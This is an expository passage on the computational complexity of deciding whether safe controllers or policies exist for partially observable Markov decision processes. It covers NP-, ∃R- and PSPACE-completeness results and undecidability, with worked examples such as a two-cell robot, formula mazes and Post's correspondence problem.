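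The proof depends on the agent having limited memory. With two memory states, the agent can answer "false" the first time it sees x₁ and "true" the second time, and so reach the goal in two moves. With one memory state per clause, it can reach the goal for any formula, satisfiable or not, because it always knows which clause it is in. The existence question for controllers is NP-complete because the memory limit is part of the input and may be one. *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2025) describes controllers of this kind as a decidable, NP-complete fragment of an otherwise undecidable problem.

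The number of observations also matters. Vlassis, Littman and Barber (2012), in *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs*, point out that the question is trivial for a deterministic agent that observes nothing and remembers nothing. Such an agent repeats one action forever, so an algorithm can check each action in turn. More generally, if the numbers of observations and memory states stay fixed while the world grows, the number of deterministic controllers grows only polynomially with the number of actions. Trying them all then takes polynomial time, though the polynomial can be enormous.

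### Counting the controllers

A deterministic controller with k memory states has k · |Z| rows, where |Z| is the number of observations, and k · |A| possible entries for each row, where |A| is the number of actions. That makes (k · |A|)^(k · |Z|) controllers. With four actions, five observations and a world of 50 states, the numbers are:

| Memory states | Controllers | Unknowns when checking one |
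|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 50 |
| 2 | about 1.1 × 10⁹ | 100 |
| 3 | about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ | 150 |
| 4 | about 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 200 |

Each check in the third row requires solving 150 linear equations. At a million checks per second, checking all 12¹⁵ controllers would take almost 500 years. Swapping the names of the two memory states other than the starting one gives an equivalent controller, but skipping these duplicates would only halve the time.

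The same pattern appears in the benchmarks of Heck and colleagues. One of them, an obstacle course, has 468 states when the controller has one memory state, 936 with two and 1,404 with three. Each candidate here pairs a controller with one of several versions of the world it has to work in, and the number of candidates rises from about 3 million to 9 × 10²³ and then to 10⁴⁷. All four programs in their comparison settled the question for one memory state, but none reported a result for two or three.

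### Proving that no controller works

The tables of upper bounds that prove no safe policy exists under full observation are still valid for a controller that sees less, because seeing less can't help. But the bounds may be far too high, as they were for fixed sequences of actions. For the two-cell robot without the slipping wheels, the best table gives both L and R the value 1, while the best deterministic memoryless policy achieves 0.

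The table fails because it takes the best action in each state separately, "right" in L and "up" in R. Under full observation, some policy makes all these choices, so the bound is exact. When L and R share an observation, the two choices have to be the same, and the inequalities cannot express this constraint.

Sometimes a short argument still settles the question. Suppose the robot with slipping wheels has to reach the goal with probability at least 0.95. If it could see its position, it would keep trying to move right until it arrived in R, and would succeed with certainty. Without that information, it still has to move right first, since any other move kills it. It is then in R with probability 0.9 and in L with probability 0.1, and the camera picture is the same in both. Moving up succeeds only from R, and any other move loses at least the 0.9 chance of success from R. So no policy, whatever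 its memory, can succeed with probability above 0.9, and the 0.95 requirement cannot be met.

Nobody knows how to produce such an argument for every POMDP. If a short one always existed, the mazes made from formulas would have one too, so every unsatisfiable formula would have a short proof that it is unsatisfiable. NP would then equal coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers always have short witnesses. Most researchers expect the two classes to differ.

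One can always split the question into cases. One first assumes that the controller moves right on "corridor", then computes the table of bounds for the remaining choices as if the agent could see everything. If the bound is below the threshold, every controller with that choice fails. Otherwise, one fixes another choice and repeats the process. The complete set of cases is a proof, but it may be exponentially long.

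The length of the proof depends surprisingly little on the number of candidates. In a rover benchmark, the program of Heck and colleagues took three iterations to establish that none of about 10⁶⁰⁴ candidate controllers works. In another benchmark, dpm-switch, it took 284,920 iterations with 7 × 10³⁶ candidates.

### Controllers with a clock

A robot that can read a clock doesn't need the extra bit, because it can move right at step 1 and up at step 2. Bovy and colleagues study controllers whose action rule and memory rule may both change from one step to the next, over a horizon at most polynomial in the size of the model. They prove that the existence question is NP-complete for these controllers too.

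The proof that the problem is in NP treats the memory as part of the world, as before, and then uses a result from 2003, which implies that a controller with a clock gains nothing by choosing at random. Suppose everything the controller does is fixed except at one step, say the fifth. For each observation and memory state at that step, its chance of success is a weighted average over its possible choices, so always making the best choice does at least as well. The same argument then applies to the other steps, one at a time. Without a clock the argument fails because a controller may use the same row of its table several times. The two-cell robot uses its "corridor" row twice and needs a different action each time.

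The problem is still hard when the agent has a clock, but the maze made from a formula can't prove this, because the agent could use the clock to tell the first x₁ from the second. The proof in the previous section does work. An agent that has a clock but observes nothing follows a fixed sequence of actions, and that section showed that finding a good fixed sequence is NP-complete. In that proof the agent assigns each variable at the same step whichever clause came up, so the clock doesn't reveal the clause.

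Deciding whether a safe policy exists is still NP-hard for an agent with a clock and no other memory, even if the agent sometimes sees the state. Bovy and colleagues also consider a world in which the agent sees the true state with probability 1/2 at each step and otherwise sees nothing. There is a small chance that it sees nothing for the whole run. If it must never incur a penalty, its actions in that run have to form a satisfying assignment.

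This result depends on requiring that the agent never incur a penalty. Over 20 steps, the chance of never seeing the state is about one in a million. If the requirement allowed a penalty in one run out of a thousand, the agent could incur one in every run where it never sees the state and still meet the requirement, so the proof would no longer work.

### Settling for a nearly optimal controller

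Lusena and colleagues show that settling for a policy somewhat worse than the best does not, in general, avoid the hard search. They call a polynomial-time algorithm an ε-approximation if the policy it returns is always worth at least (1 − ε) times as much as the best one. With ε = 0.9, for example, the policy needs only a tenth of the best policy's value.

They adapt the maze by paying the agent 1 for reaching the dead end and 2/(1 − ε), rounded up, for reaching the goal. For ε = 0.9 the goal pays 20. If the formula is satisfiable, the best policy earns 20, so the algorithm has to return a policy that earns at least 2. But every deterministic policy earns either 1 or 20, so it has to return one that earns 20, which is a satisfying assignment. If the formula is unsatisfiable, every policy earns 1. One look at what the returned policy earns therefore settles whether the formula is satisfiable.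 The same works for every ε below 1, so an ε-approximation for memoryless policies exists only if P equals NP. (Paying 1 at the dead end avoids a technical problem, because the relative error would otherwise involve dividing by zero.)

Unless P equals NP, the maze also rules out a much weaker guarantee: no polynomial-time algorithm always finds a policy at least as good as the average one. Of the 16 assignments for the two-clause formula, 12 satisfy it, so the average probability of reaching the goal is 0.75, and only a policy that always succeeds exceeds that. If just one assignment out of 2¹⁰⁰ works, the average is close to zero, but a policy still has to encode that assignment to match it. Picking a policy at random achieves the average in expectation, but a particular pick can fall below it.

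For an agent that observes nothing but has a clock, the earlier proof gives a smaller gap between satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas. If a formula with ten clauses is unsatisfiable, a fixed sequence of actions can still succeed with probability up to 0.9, compared with 1 if it is satisfiable. Lusena and colleagues widen this gap by chaining together m² copies of the problem, where m is the number of clauses. The goal of each copy is the start of the next, each copy draws a new random clause, and failing in any copy ends the run.

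With ten clauses there are 100 copies, so if the formula is unsatisfiable, the agent succeeds with probability at most 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. If the formula is satisfiable, the agent can still succeed with probability 1 by repeating the satisfying assignment in every copy. An algorithm that came within any fixed factor of the best sequence could therefore tell the two cases apart, at least for large enough formulas.

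Lusena and colleagues prove that the existence question for memoryless policies is still NP-complete, and approximation still as hard as with a finite horizon, when the agent's payoff is a discounted sum over infinitely many steps or a long-run average.

These results all concern the worst case. Lusena and colleagues say that existing algorithms are both fast and close to optimal for many POMDPs, and that only the guarantee is missing. A safety requirement often doesn't need that guarantee. If a heuristic search produces a controller, solving the controller's linear equations shows whether it meets the threshold, however far it is from optimal.

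This works only if the heuristic produces a checkable controller. Lusena and colleagues mention a popular method that doesn't, in which the agent works out which state it is most likely to be in and acts as if it were certain. The agent must track the probability of every state, and these probabilities can take infinitely many values, so there is no small table of memory states from which to build the chain.

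## Controllers that choose at random

A deterministic controller fits into a short table, so guessing one and checking it puts the existence question in NP. If the controller may choose at random, its table contains probabilities, and a probability can need any number of digits. Allowing random choices usually makes the existence question harder, though in one case it becomes easier.

The robot with two identical-looking cells has to move right in L and then up in R, but without memory it must use the same probabilities in both cells. If it moves right with probability p and up with probability 1 − p, it reaches the goal with probability p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1/2, where it succeeds a quarter of the time. Any chance of moving left or down only lowers this. Random choice partly substitutes for memory here, since deterministic memoryless policies never succeed and one bit of memory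 is enough to always succeed.

The existence question is now whether some p makes the success probability, the polynomial p(1 − p), large enough. If the robot must succeed with probability at least 0.2, any p between about 0.276 and 0.724 works. If it must succeed with probability at least 0.3, no p works. Since 1/4 − p(1 − p) equals (p − 1/2)², which is never negative, the success probability is at most 1/4 for all the infinitely many values of p.

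If the robot's wheels sometimes slip, leaving it where it was, its probability x of success from L satisfies x = p(0.9(1 − p) + 0.1x), so x = 0.9p(1 − p)/(1 − 0.1p). The best p is 10 − 3√10, or about 0.513, and the robot then succeeds with probability about 0.237. The exact values of both are irrational.

### Markov chains with unknown probabilities

A parametric Markov chain is a Markov chain in which some transition probabilities are formulas containing unknowns, called parameters. Giving the parameters values produces an ordinary chain, which one can check by solving linear equations. The existence question is whether some choice of values makes the chain meet the requirement.

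The parameters can also come from something other than a controller. Junges, Katoen and colleagues give the example of Knuth and Yao's procedure for simulating a die with coin tosses. With a fair coin, each face comes up with probability 1/6. If the procedure alternates between two unfair coins, which land heads with probability 2/5 and 7/10, a two comes up with probability only 1/10. One can then ask how unfair the coins may be if a two must still come up with probability above 3/20.

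The difficulty comes from using the same parameter in several places. If the robot could choose a separate p for L and R, it would choose 1 for L and 0 for R and always succeed.

Junges, Jansen and colleagues prove that looking for a randomised controller is a problem of this kind. In their example from the previous section, one controller gave a transition the probability 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.15. If the controller's choices are left open, the probability is p × 0.6 × q, where p is the probability that the controller picks the action and q is the probability that it then stays in the same memory state. The parameters are the same wherever the observation and memory state are the same. Each choice of parameter values gives the induced chain of one controller, and every controller with the same number of memory states corresponds to some choice of values.

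With k memory states, |Z| observations and |A| actions, the chain has k · |Z| · (k · |A| − 1) parameters. For four actions and five observations, the chain has 15 parameters for a memoryless policy, 70 for a controller with two memory states and 165 for one with three.

The translation also works in the other direction for simple parametric chains, where every probability is a constant, a parameter x or its complement 1 − x. Each state with outgoing probabilities x and 1 − x becomes a state with observation "x" and two actions. A memoryless policy then chooses one probability for each observation, which is the same as choosing a value for each parameter. Finding controllers and finding parameter values are therefore equally hard.

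One can also solve the chain's equations with the letters left in, which gives one polynomial divided by another, like the formula for the slipping robot. Winkler, Junges and colleagues (2019) note in *On the Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* that the number of terms grows polynomially with the number of states but exponentially with the number of parameters. If the number of parameters is fixed but the number of states is not, an algorithm can answer the existence question in polynomial time.

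### Some chance of success, or certainty

Random choice makes the search easier if the agent only needs some chance of reaching the goal. For deterministic memoryless policies, deciding whether this chance can be above 0 is NP-complete, as the maze made from a formula showed. A randomised policy can give every action a positive probability. Every route that any policy could take then has a positive probability, so a graph search can decide this in polynomial time.

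If the agent has to reach the goal with probability exactly 1, the question is NP-complete even if the controller can choose at random. It is in NP because the answer depends only on which transitions are possible, so a witness only has to list whether each parameter is 0, 1 or in between.

Junges, Katoen and colleagues take their hardness proof from work by Ventsislav Chonev. The proof turns a formula into a chain with one coin for each variable. For each variable, a parameter x is the probability that its coin lands on "true". The chain first tosses each coin twice and fails if the two tosses differ. The two tosses agree with probability x² + (1 − x)², which is below 1 unless x is 0 or 1. The chain can therefore be certain to succeed only if each coin always lands the same way, which assigns true or false to each variable.

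The chain then tests the clauses in rounds. With m clauses, each round ends the run in success with probability 1/(m + 1), and otherwise the chain draws one of the clauses at random. The chain uses the parameters to pick a variable from that clause, and the run fails if a toss of that variable's coin doesn't make the clause true. If the formula is satisfiable, the run succeeds with probability 1 for some choice of parameters.

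If the formula is unsatisfiable, there is always a clause in which each variable fails the toss with probability at least 1/2. Otherwise, rounding each coin to its likelier side would satisfy the formula. In each round, the chance of failing on this clause is therefore at least half the chance of succeeding, so the overall probability of success is at most 2/3. This makes it NP-hard to decide whether that probability can exceed 2/3 as well.

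### Agents that observe and remember nothing

Vlassis and colleagues study "blind" controllers, which use the same probability distribution over actions at every step, whatever has happened. They prove that the existence question is NP-hard for these controllers, though it is trivial if the controller must always take the same action.

The proof uses independent sets, which are sets of vertices in a graph with no edge between any two of them. Deciding whether a graph has an independent set of a given size is NP-complete, even if every vertex has exactly three neighbours. The proof turns the graph into an MDP with a state and an action for each vertex. The action for vertex v takes the agent to v from any state. The agent incurs a cost whenever it picks the vertex it is already at or one of that vertex's neighbours.

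Each pick is an independent draw from the same distribution, so apart from a fixed amount for the first step, the agent's expected cost is the probability that two draws give the same vertex or two neighbouring ones.

If an agent draws from all eight corners of a cube equally, two draws collide with probability 4/8, since each corner collides with itself and the three corners it shares an edge with. If it draws equally from only four corners, no two of which share an edge, two draws collide only when they are the same corner, which happens with probability 1/4.

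A 1965 theorem of Motzkin and Straus shows that this is the best possible. Suppose the distribution gives weight to two neighbouring vertices. Drawing one and then the other counts as a collision, just as drawing the same one twice does, so moving weight from one to the other changes the collision probability at a constant rate. The probability doesn't rise in at least one of the two directions, and the agent can keep moving weight that way until one of the vertices has none left. Repeating this leaves weight only on vertices that are not neighbours. With k such vertices, two draws are the same with probability at least 1/k.

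The lowest possible collision probability is therefore 1 divided by the size of the largest independent set. A blind controller for the cube can achieve 1/4 but not 1/5, because the cube has an independent set of four corners but none of five. An algorithm that could always determine which collision probabilities are achievable could also find the size of the largest independent set in any such graph.

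Some special cases are still easy. Vlassis and colleagues describe one in which each action is as likely to move the agent from one state to another as to move it back, and each state's cost is a fixed negative multiple of its starting probability. Choosing at random has no advantage in this case, so checking each action once is enough to find the best controller.

In *Stochastic Control via Entropy Compression*, Achlioptas, Iliopoulos and Vlassis (2016) study an agent that does make observations. It watches a row of possibly faulty warning lights, one for each flaw in a system, and always acts on the highest-priority light that is on. They prove that the agent almost certainly reaches a flawless state quickly if its actions against each flaw vary enough and rarely cause other flaws. Finding a controller that meets this condition is enough to show that a working policy exists, so no exhaustive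 search is needed, but a controller that doesn't meet it may still work.

### Square roots and digits

The independent-set proof doesn't show whether the existence question for blind controllers is in NP. A second construction by Vlassis and colleagues suggests that membership in NP would be very hard to prove.

Suppose an agent starts in one of two rooms with equal probability and cannot tell which. Each step it stays in room 1 has a cost of 2, and each step it stays in room 2 has a cost of 3. Action 1 gets the agent out of room 1 but does nothing in room 2, and action 2 does the reverse. Once the agent is out, the cost is 0. The total cost is a weighted average over all steps, with each step weighted 8/9 as much as the one before.

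If the agent picks action 1 with probability p, its expected cost is

J(p) = ½ · [2/(1 + 8p) + 3/(1 + 8(1 − p))]

Always picking action 1 gives a cost of about 1.61, and always picking action 2 gives about 1.17. Tossing a fair coin at each step to choose between them gives exactly 0.5. The best probability for action 1 is (10√6 − 21)/8, or about 0.437, which gives a cost of (√2 + √3)²/20, or about 0.495.

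Any particular fraction is still easy to check. For p = 7/16 the cost is exactly 49/99, about half a millionth above the optimum. This controller meets a limit of 0.49495 but not a limit of 0.494949, which p = 0.4369 does meet. The closer the limit is to the optimum, the more digits a compliant controller may need. Guess-and-check puts the problem in NP only if the number of digits stays moderate for every instance, and nobody has proved that it does.

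With n rooms and integer costs c₁ to cₙ, the same construction gives an optimal cost proportional to (√c₁ + … + √cₙ)². Deciding whether a blind controller can meet a suitable cost limit is then the same as deciding whether √c₁ + … + √cₙ is at most some whole number d. The sum can be very close to d. For example, √6 + √57 is about 9.9993. With many square roots the difference could be much smaller, and nobody has found a good general bound on how many digits the comparison requires.

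Researchers conjecture that comparing sums of square roots takes only polynomial time, but nobody has shown even that the problem is in NP. Vlassis and colleagues note that its exact complexity has been open for at least 35 years. Proving that the existence question for blind controllers is in NP would also prove that comparing sums of square roots is in NP.

### When only an irrational controller will do

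In the example with the two rooms, a fraction always works if the limit is itself a fraction that some controller can meet. But this isn't true in general. Extend the robot's corridor to four identical-looking cells, where moving right leads to the next cell, and moving up reaches the goal from the third or fourth cell but is fatal in the first two. (Moving right from the fourth cell is also fatal.) The robot has to move right twice and then up on either the third or the fourth move. If it moves right with probability p each time, it succeeds with probability

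p²(1 − p) + p³(1 − p) = p²(1 − p²)

The probability p²(1 − p²) is highest when p² = 1/2, where it equals 1/4. If the requirement is "at least 1/4", exactly one memoryless policy meets it, with p = 1/√2, which is irrational. If the requirement is "more than 1/4", no memoryless policy meets it. If the requirement is lowered to "at least 0.2499", a rational p is enough, since p = 0.7 gives exactly 0.2499.

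A single square root is easy to describe in other ways, for example as "the positive solution of p² = 1/2". But with many parameters, the only compliant values may be those that solve a large system of polynomial equations, and nobody knows of a short witness that always works.

### The exact complexity

These problems are all in ∃R because each translates efficiently into asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. The system has one unknown for each parameter and one for each state's probability of reaching the target. The chain's equations multiply these unknowns together, so they are no longer linear. The threshold adds one more inequality.

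In an ordinary chain, a graph search finds the states that cannot reach the target, but setting a parameter to 0 can remove a transition and so change which states can reach it. Junges, Katoen and colleagues therefore give each state a rank as a further unknown. A non-target state counts as able to reach the target only if it has a possible transition to a lower-ranked state that also counts as able to reach it.

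For the reverse direction, Junges, Katoen and colleagues show how to turn any polynomial into a parametric chain. The obstacle is that polynomials can have negative terms, while the probabilities of different routes can only add up. Their example is y − 2x²y. The product x²y is the probability that three tosses all succeed, two with a coin of bias x and one with a coin of bias y. Subtracting it is the same as adding the probability that one of the tosses fails and then subtracting 1:

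−x²y = (1 − x)xy + (1 − x)y + (1 − y) − 1

The polynomial therefore equals a sum of positive terms minus 2. Adding 2 and dividing by 8 gives the probability that a chain with a random first step and a few coin tosses reaches its target. The polynomial is at most 0 for some x and y between 0 and 1 exactly when this probability can be at most 1/4.

Whether a polynomial of degree four that is never negative has a zero in this range is already an ∃R-hard question. Winkler and colleagues use this to classify the variants, where a parametric MDP is an MDP whose transition probabilities contain parameters:

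| Question | "At least" or "at most" | "More than" or "less than" | Number of parameters fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a parametric chain meet the threshold for some parameter values? | ∃R-complete | NP-hard, exact class unknown | In P |
| Does a parametric MDP meet it for some parameter values and some policy? | ∃R-complete | NP-hard, exact class unknown | In NP |
| Does a parametric MDP meet it for some parameter values and every policy? | ∃R-complete | ∃R-complete | In NP |

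Randomised controllers with a given number of memory states are equivalent to parametric chains, so the first row also covers them. "Falls with probability at most 0.05" is therefore in the ∃R-complete column, and "less than 0.05" is in the unknown one. The known proof fails for strict thresholds because it relies on polynomials that touch zero without going below it, like (p² − 1/2)², which is zero only at an irrational probability. A polynomial that exceeds a strict threshold at one point also exceeds it at nearby fractions, so the solution can't be a single irrational point.

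In the last row, the agent chooses the parameters and an opponent chooses the actions. Junges, Katoen and colleagues illustrate this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the agent fixes its probabilities for each round and the opponent, Eve, can choose the best reply to them. The agent's probabilities must work against every choice Eve can make, so they have to satisfy many inequalities at once. Deciding whether a system of strict inequalities has a solution is ∃R-hard, although nobody has proved this for a single strict inequality.

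### One controller for several possible worlds

A designer may not know which environment the agent will face. Bovy and colleagues study a single controller that must work in each of several possible environments, which share their states, actions and observations but can differ in their transition probabilities, rewards or sensors. The controller can track the time step and acts over a fixed horizon, and its score is its lowest expected reward across the environments. Checking a given controller only requires evaluating one Markov chain per environment.

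With one environment, a controller with a clock gains nothing from random choice, so the existence question is NP-complete. With several environments, random choice can help. For example, a blind agent that makes two moves might succeed in one environment only by moving left twice, and in another only by moving right twice. Any fixed sequence of moves then fails in at least one environment.

If the agent has a clock but no memory, it moves left with some probability p at the first step and q at the second. It succeeds with probability pq in one world and (1 − p)(1 − q) in the other. At least one of these is 1/4 or less, so the best it can guarantee is 1/4, which it achieves by tossing a fair coin at each step. With two memory states, the agent can toss a fair coin once before it starts, remember the result and move the same way twice, which succeeds with probability 1/2 in each world.

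The agent without memory cannot coordinate its two tosses, so it is like a team of two players who must randomise separately against a common opponent. Finding the best strategy for such a team is ∃R-hard. Bovy and colleagues reduce this problem to theirs by treating each step as a team member and the choice of environment as the opponent. They prove that finding policies whose only memory is a clock is ∃R-complete for several environments.

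This is true even if the agent sees which state it is in, although that problem takes only polynomial time with a single environment. The proof adds environments in which the states have different labels, so that the agent cannot use what it sees at the second step to work out what its first move was.

More memory makes the problem easier for blind agents. Suppose there are n environments and the opponent picks one at random with known probabilities. The agent then faces a single blind problem, for which some fixed sequence of actions is optimal. A classical theorem on two-player games implies that the agent does best against the worst environment by choosing at random among at most n such sequences.

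If there are n environments, a controller with at least n memory states can store which sequence it has drawn, so it does as well as any policy. The n sequences are a short witness, since linear programming finds the best probabilities for them. The existence question is therefore NP-complete for such controllers.

Bovy and colleagues also prove that this cutoff is sharp. The problem is ∃R-complete if the number of memory states only has to be at least a fixed fraction, such as 99%, of the number of environments. A controller with too little memory can only produce certain combinations of moves, and deciding whether any of them is good enough is again a question about polynomials.

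The cutoff doesn't apply to agents that make observations. Such an agent may have to remember something it has seen, which can use up the memory it needs to coordinate its moves. Bovy and colleagues prove that the problem for these agents is ∃R-complete even with as many memory states as environments. They leave open whether any larger amount of memory would put the problem back in NP.

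## Agents with unlimited memory

A limit on memory can rule out every safe policy. Suppose an agent watches a lamp flash 30 times, each time randomly red or green, and must then repeat the sequence by pressing a red or a green button. Only one press counts, and it is chosen at random before the first flash. The agent never learns which press it is, and choosing the wrong colour for it is fatal.

To be certain of surviving, a controller must finish the flashes in a different memory state for each of the 2³⁰ (about a billion) possible sequences. If two sequences led to the same memory state, the controller would respond to both identically, and for one of them it would sometimes press a wrong button. The model needs only about 4,500 states to record how far the run has got, the latest flash, which press counts and the correct colour for that press. Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol (2013) report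 in *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* that an agent can also need exponentially many memory states to be certain of reaching a goal.

A history-dependent policy has no such limit, because it may use everything the agent has seen and done.

### Setting variables for a hidden clause

Deciding whether a safe history-dependent policy exists is PSPACE-complete when the horizon is at most polynomial in the size of the model. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved this in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*.

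An algorithm can answer the question in polynomial memory by searching the possible histories one branch at a time. At each history, it adds up the values of the longer histories that could follow each action and keeps the best total. It stores only the current branch, which for 50 world states and 30 steps takes about 1,500 numbers, one for each world state at each step. But with four actions and two observations there are 8³⁰ branches, or about 10²⁷, which is far too many to search in practice.

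The hardness proof uses formulas in which an opponent sets some of the variables. Take these four clauses:

(y₁ or z₁) and (not y₁ or not z₁) and (y₂ or z₂) and (not y₂ or not z₂)

The opponent sets y₁ and y₂, and then the agent sets z₁ and z₂. The agent can always make the formula true by setting each z to the opposite of its y. In larger formulas the two sides may take turns many times, and deciding whether the agent can always win is the standard PSPACE-complete problem.

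In the POMDP built from the formula, one clause is drawn at random at the start and hidden from the agent. Coin tosses set the opponent's variables, and the agent sees the results. The agent sets its own variables by choosing actions, and the run succeeds if the hidden clause is true at the end. The state records the hidden clause, which variable is being set, the latest toss and whether the clause is true yet. It doesn't record the values of all the variables, so a formula with 100 clauses and 30 variables needs only about 12,000 states, although there are about a billion ways to set the variables.

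The agent can succeed with probability 1 exactly when it can always win the game on the formula. As in the earlier proof about fixed sequences of actions, any clause may come up, so the agent has to make all of them true. It has to do this whatever an opponent could do, because every sequence of tosses has a positive probability.

In the example, the agent has to set z₁ after seeing both tosses, so it must remember the first. An agent with a clock but no memory sees only y₂ at that point, and it sees neither toss when it sets z₂. It succeeds with probability 3/4 whatever it does.

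### Is the comparison fair?

Comparing this with checking seems unfair, because the policy counts toward the size of the check's input. With two possible observations, 30 steps and a first observation that is always the same, a full policy table needs an entry for every sequence of observations, which is 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2²⁹ = 1,073,741,823 entries. Checking takes time polynomial in the size of the table, but even reading the table takes time exponential in the number of steps.

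For full tables, the objection is mostly right. The walk through all the branches takes about 8³⁰ steps, which is the cube of 2³⁰. So if the number of actions is fixed, deciding whether a good policy exists also takes time polynomial in the length of the table. (The practical difference remains large. At a billion steps per second, a computer reads the table in about a second and walks through the branches in about 39 billion years.)

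The objection no longer holds when the policy has a short description. The agent with the lamp has a table of more than a billion entries, but its policy is "press what you saw", which takes a few lines of code and 30 bits of storage. Simulating one run of this policy takes 60 steps. Deciding whether a large enough share of all possible runs end well is a counting problem in PP, which is contained in PSPACE. The check is even easier for a small controller, because its chain is small.

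Policies that use unlimited memory don't seem to have short descriptions in general. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis show that an agent most likely cannot run an optimal policy with polynomial time and memory as it acts, even if its designer can do any amount of computation beforehand. One reason to expect this is that if every achievable requirement had a policy with a short, fast program, one could decide whether a safe policy exists by guessing the program and checking it by counting. Most researchers expect that some PSPACE problems cannot be solved this way.

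In some models a short description does always exist, and the existence question drops from PSPACE to NP. Bovy and colleagues discuss two cases:

- If the only randomness is in where the run starts, each starting state leads to a single sequence of observations under a given deterministic policy. With 50 possible starting states and 30 steps, at most 1,500 histories can occur, and the table can leave out the rest.
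- If the agent sometimes sees the true state and otherwise sees nothing, all it needs to know is the last state it saw, when it saw it and what time it is now. With 50 states and 30 steps, the table has at most 45,000 entries.

In the second case the agent learns nothing between two sightings of the true state. If it receives other observations in between, these may matter too. Bovy and colleagues prove that the question is then PSPACE-hard again, even if the agent sees the true state half the time.

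### No time limit

Over an infinite horizon, a full policy table would be infinite, so one can only check policies that have a finite description. The difficulty depends on the kind of description. For a finite-state controller, one solves the linear equations of the Markov chain it produces. For an arbitrary computer program, checking can be impossible. Suppose an agent can stay where it is or jump off a cliff, and its policy is to stay put while simulating some other program and to jump if that program ever halts. The policy is safe exactly when the program never halts, and no algorithm can decide that for every program. Deciding whether any safe policy exists is trivial here, because always staying put is safe.

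The existence question is undecidable in a POMDP too. *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 1999) proves this for plans that must reach a goal with probability above a threshold, for policies that must earn enough total reward, with or without discounting, or enough average reward per step, and for policies that must avoid certain states.

The starting point is the probabilistic automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads a string of letters and moves to a random state after each one, with probabilities that depend on the letter and the current state. The machine accepts a string if it finishes in one of its accepting states, so it accepts each string with some probability. No algorithm can decide, for every such machine and threshold, whether the machine accepts some string with probability above the threshold.

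A probabilistic automaton can be treated as a POMDP with a single observation. The letters become actions, and an extra action, "stop", leads to the goal from an accepting state and to a dead end from any other. Because the agent always receives the same observation, it can do no better than follow a fixed string of actions. So some policy reaches the goal with probability above a given threshold exactly when the automaton accepts some string with probability above that threshold.

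Such a simple machine is hard to analyse because its probabilities can store numbers with any number of digits. One way to exploit this uses a puzzle that Emil Post proved undecidable in 1946. Given a set of pairs of words, the aim is to find a sequence of pairs, with repeats allowed, whose first words join up to the same text as their second words. For example, if A is the pair (12, 1) and B is the pair (1, 21), then A followed by B gives 121 on both sides.

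The automaton represents a text by the probability that a switch is on. Reading 121 as digits after the point in base 3 gives 1/3 + 2/9 + 1/27 = 16/27, so the switch should be on with probability 16/27. A fixed rule for each pair achieves this. For the first word of A, the switch comes on with probability 5/9 if it was off and stays on with probability 6/9 if it was on. For the first word of B, the two probabilities are 1/3 and 2/3. Each new word goes to the front of the text, so the agent has to play B and then A, which gives 1/3 × 6/9 + 2/3 × 5/9 = 16/27.

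Let x be the probability for the first words and y the probability for the second words. The model has to test whether x and y are equal, and it does so by drawing one of three tests at random before the agent plays:

| Test | Drawn with probability | Succeeds if | Success probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One switch for each side | 1/2 | Both are on | xy |
| Two independent switches for the first words | 1/4 | They are not both on | 1 − x² |
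| Two independent switches for the second words | 1/4 | They are not both on | 1 − y² |

The overall probability of success is

xy/2 + (1 − x²)/4 + (1 − y²)/4 = 1/2 − (x − y)²/4

This is 1/2 if the two texts are the same and less than 1/2 if they differ. Playing only A, for instance, gives x = 5/9 and y = 1/3, and a success probability of about 0.488. If stopping before playing any pair is fatal, the agent can reach the goal with probability at least 1/2 exactly when the puzzle has a solution. An algorithm that answered the existence question for every POMDP would therefore solve every puzzle of this kind. The model has only 15 states, however long the words are. (A small bonus that shrinks quickly with each pair played makes the argument work for "more than 1/2" as well.)

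In this construction, a near miss can come arbitrarily close to 1/2, but allowing an inexact threshold doesn't make the question decidable. Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol cite a proof that it stays undecidable even with a guarantee that either some string succeeds with probability at least 0.99 or every string succeeds with probability at most 0.01. It also stays undecidable if the agent is limited to finite controllers of any size, because such controllers can play any finite string.

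Discounted reward is an exception. Madani and colleagues say that their results also apply to approximation, but Chatterjee, Saona and Ziliotto (2019), in *The Complexity of POMDPs with Long-run Average Objectives*, note that approximating the best discounted reward is decidable. If the reward at each step is at most 1 and counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, everything after step 100 adds less than 0.0003 in total. An algorithm can therefore solve the problem for 100 steps and ignore the rest. Using more steps makes the result more accurate, so the algorithm can eventually determine whether the best value is above or below a threshold, unless the two are exactly equal. This method doesn't work when the objective is to reach a goal, because a late success counts as much as an early one.

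Letting the agent see more can also make the problem decidable. Bovy and colleagues report that if every state has a positive chance of being revealed to the agent, an algorithm can decide whether some policy reaches a goal with a given probability. The puzzle construction doesn't meet this condition, because the agent must never see the switches.

### Listing every controller

Although the problem is undecidable, it is easier to confirm that a suitable policy exists than that none does. Suppose some policy reaches the goal with probability 0.52 and the requirement is "more than 0.5". The probability of having reached the goal by step N rises towards 0.52, so it passes 0.5 at some finite step, say step 400. What the policy does after that doesn't affect whether it meets the requirement. Its first 400 steps fit into a finite table, so a controller with one memory state for each history can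 carry them out.

A simple procedure therefore finds a compliant policy whenever one exists. It checks every deterministic controller with one memory state, then every one with two, and so on. This makes the problem recursively enumerable, meaning that some procedure eventually confirms every "yes" answer.

If no compliant policy exists, the procedure runs forever, and nobody watching it can tell whether it is about to succeed. No second procedure can eventually confirm every "no", because running the two side by side until one answered would decide an undecidable question. For some models, it is still possible to prove that no policy works. For example, no policy can get the robot with slipping wheels to its goal with probability above 0.9.

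For the same reason, no algorithm can compute a limit on how much memory the agent needs. If one could, checking every controller up to that size would decide whether a safe policy exists.

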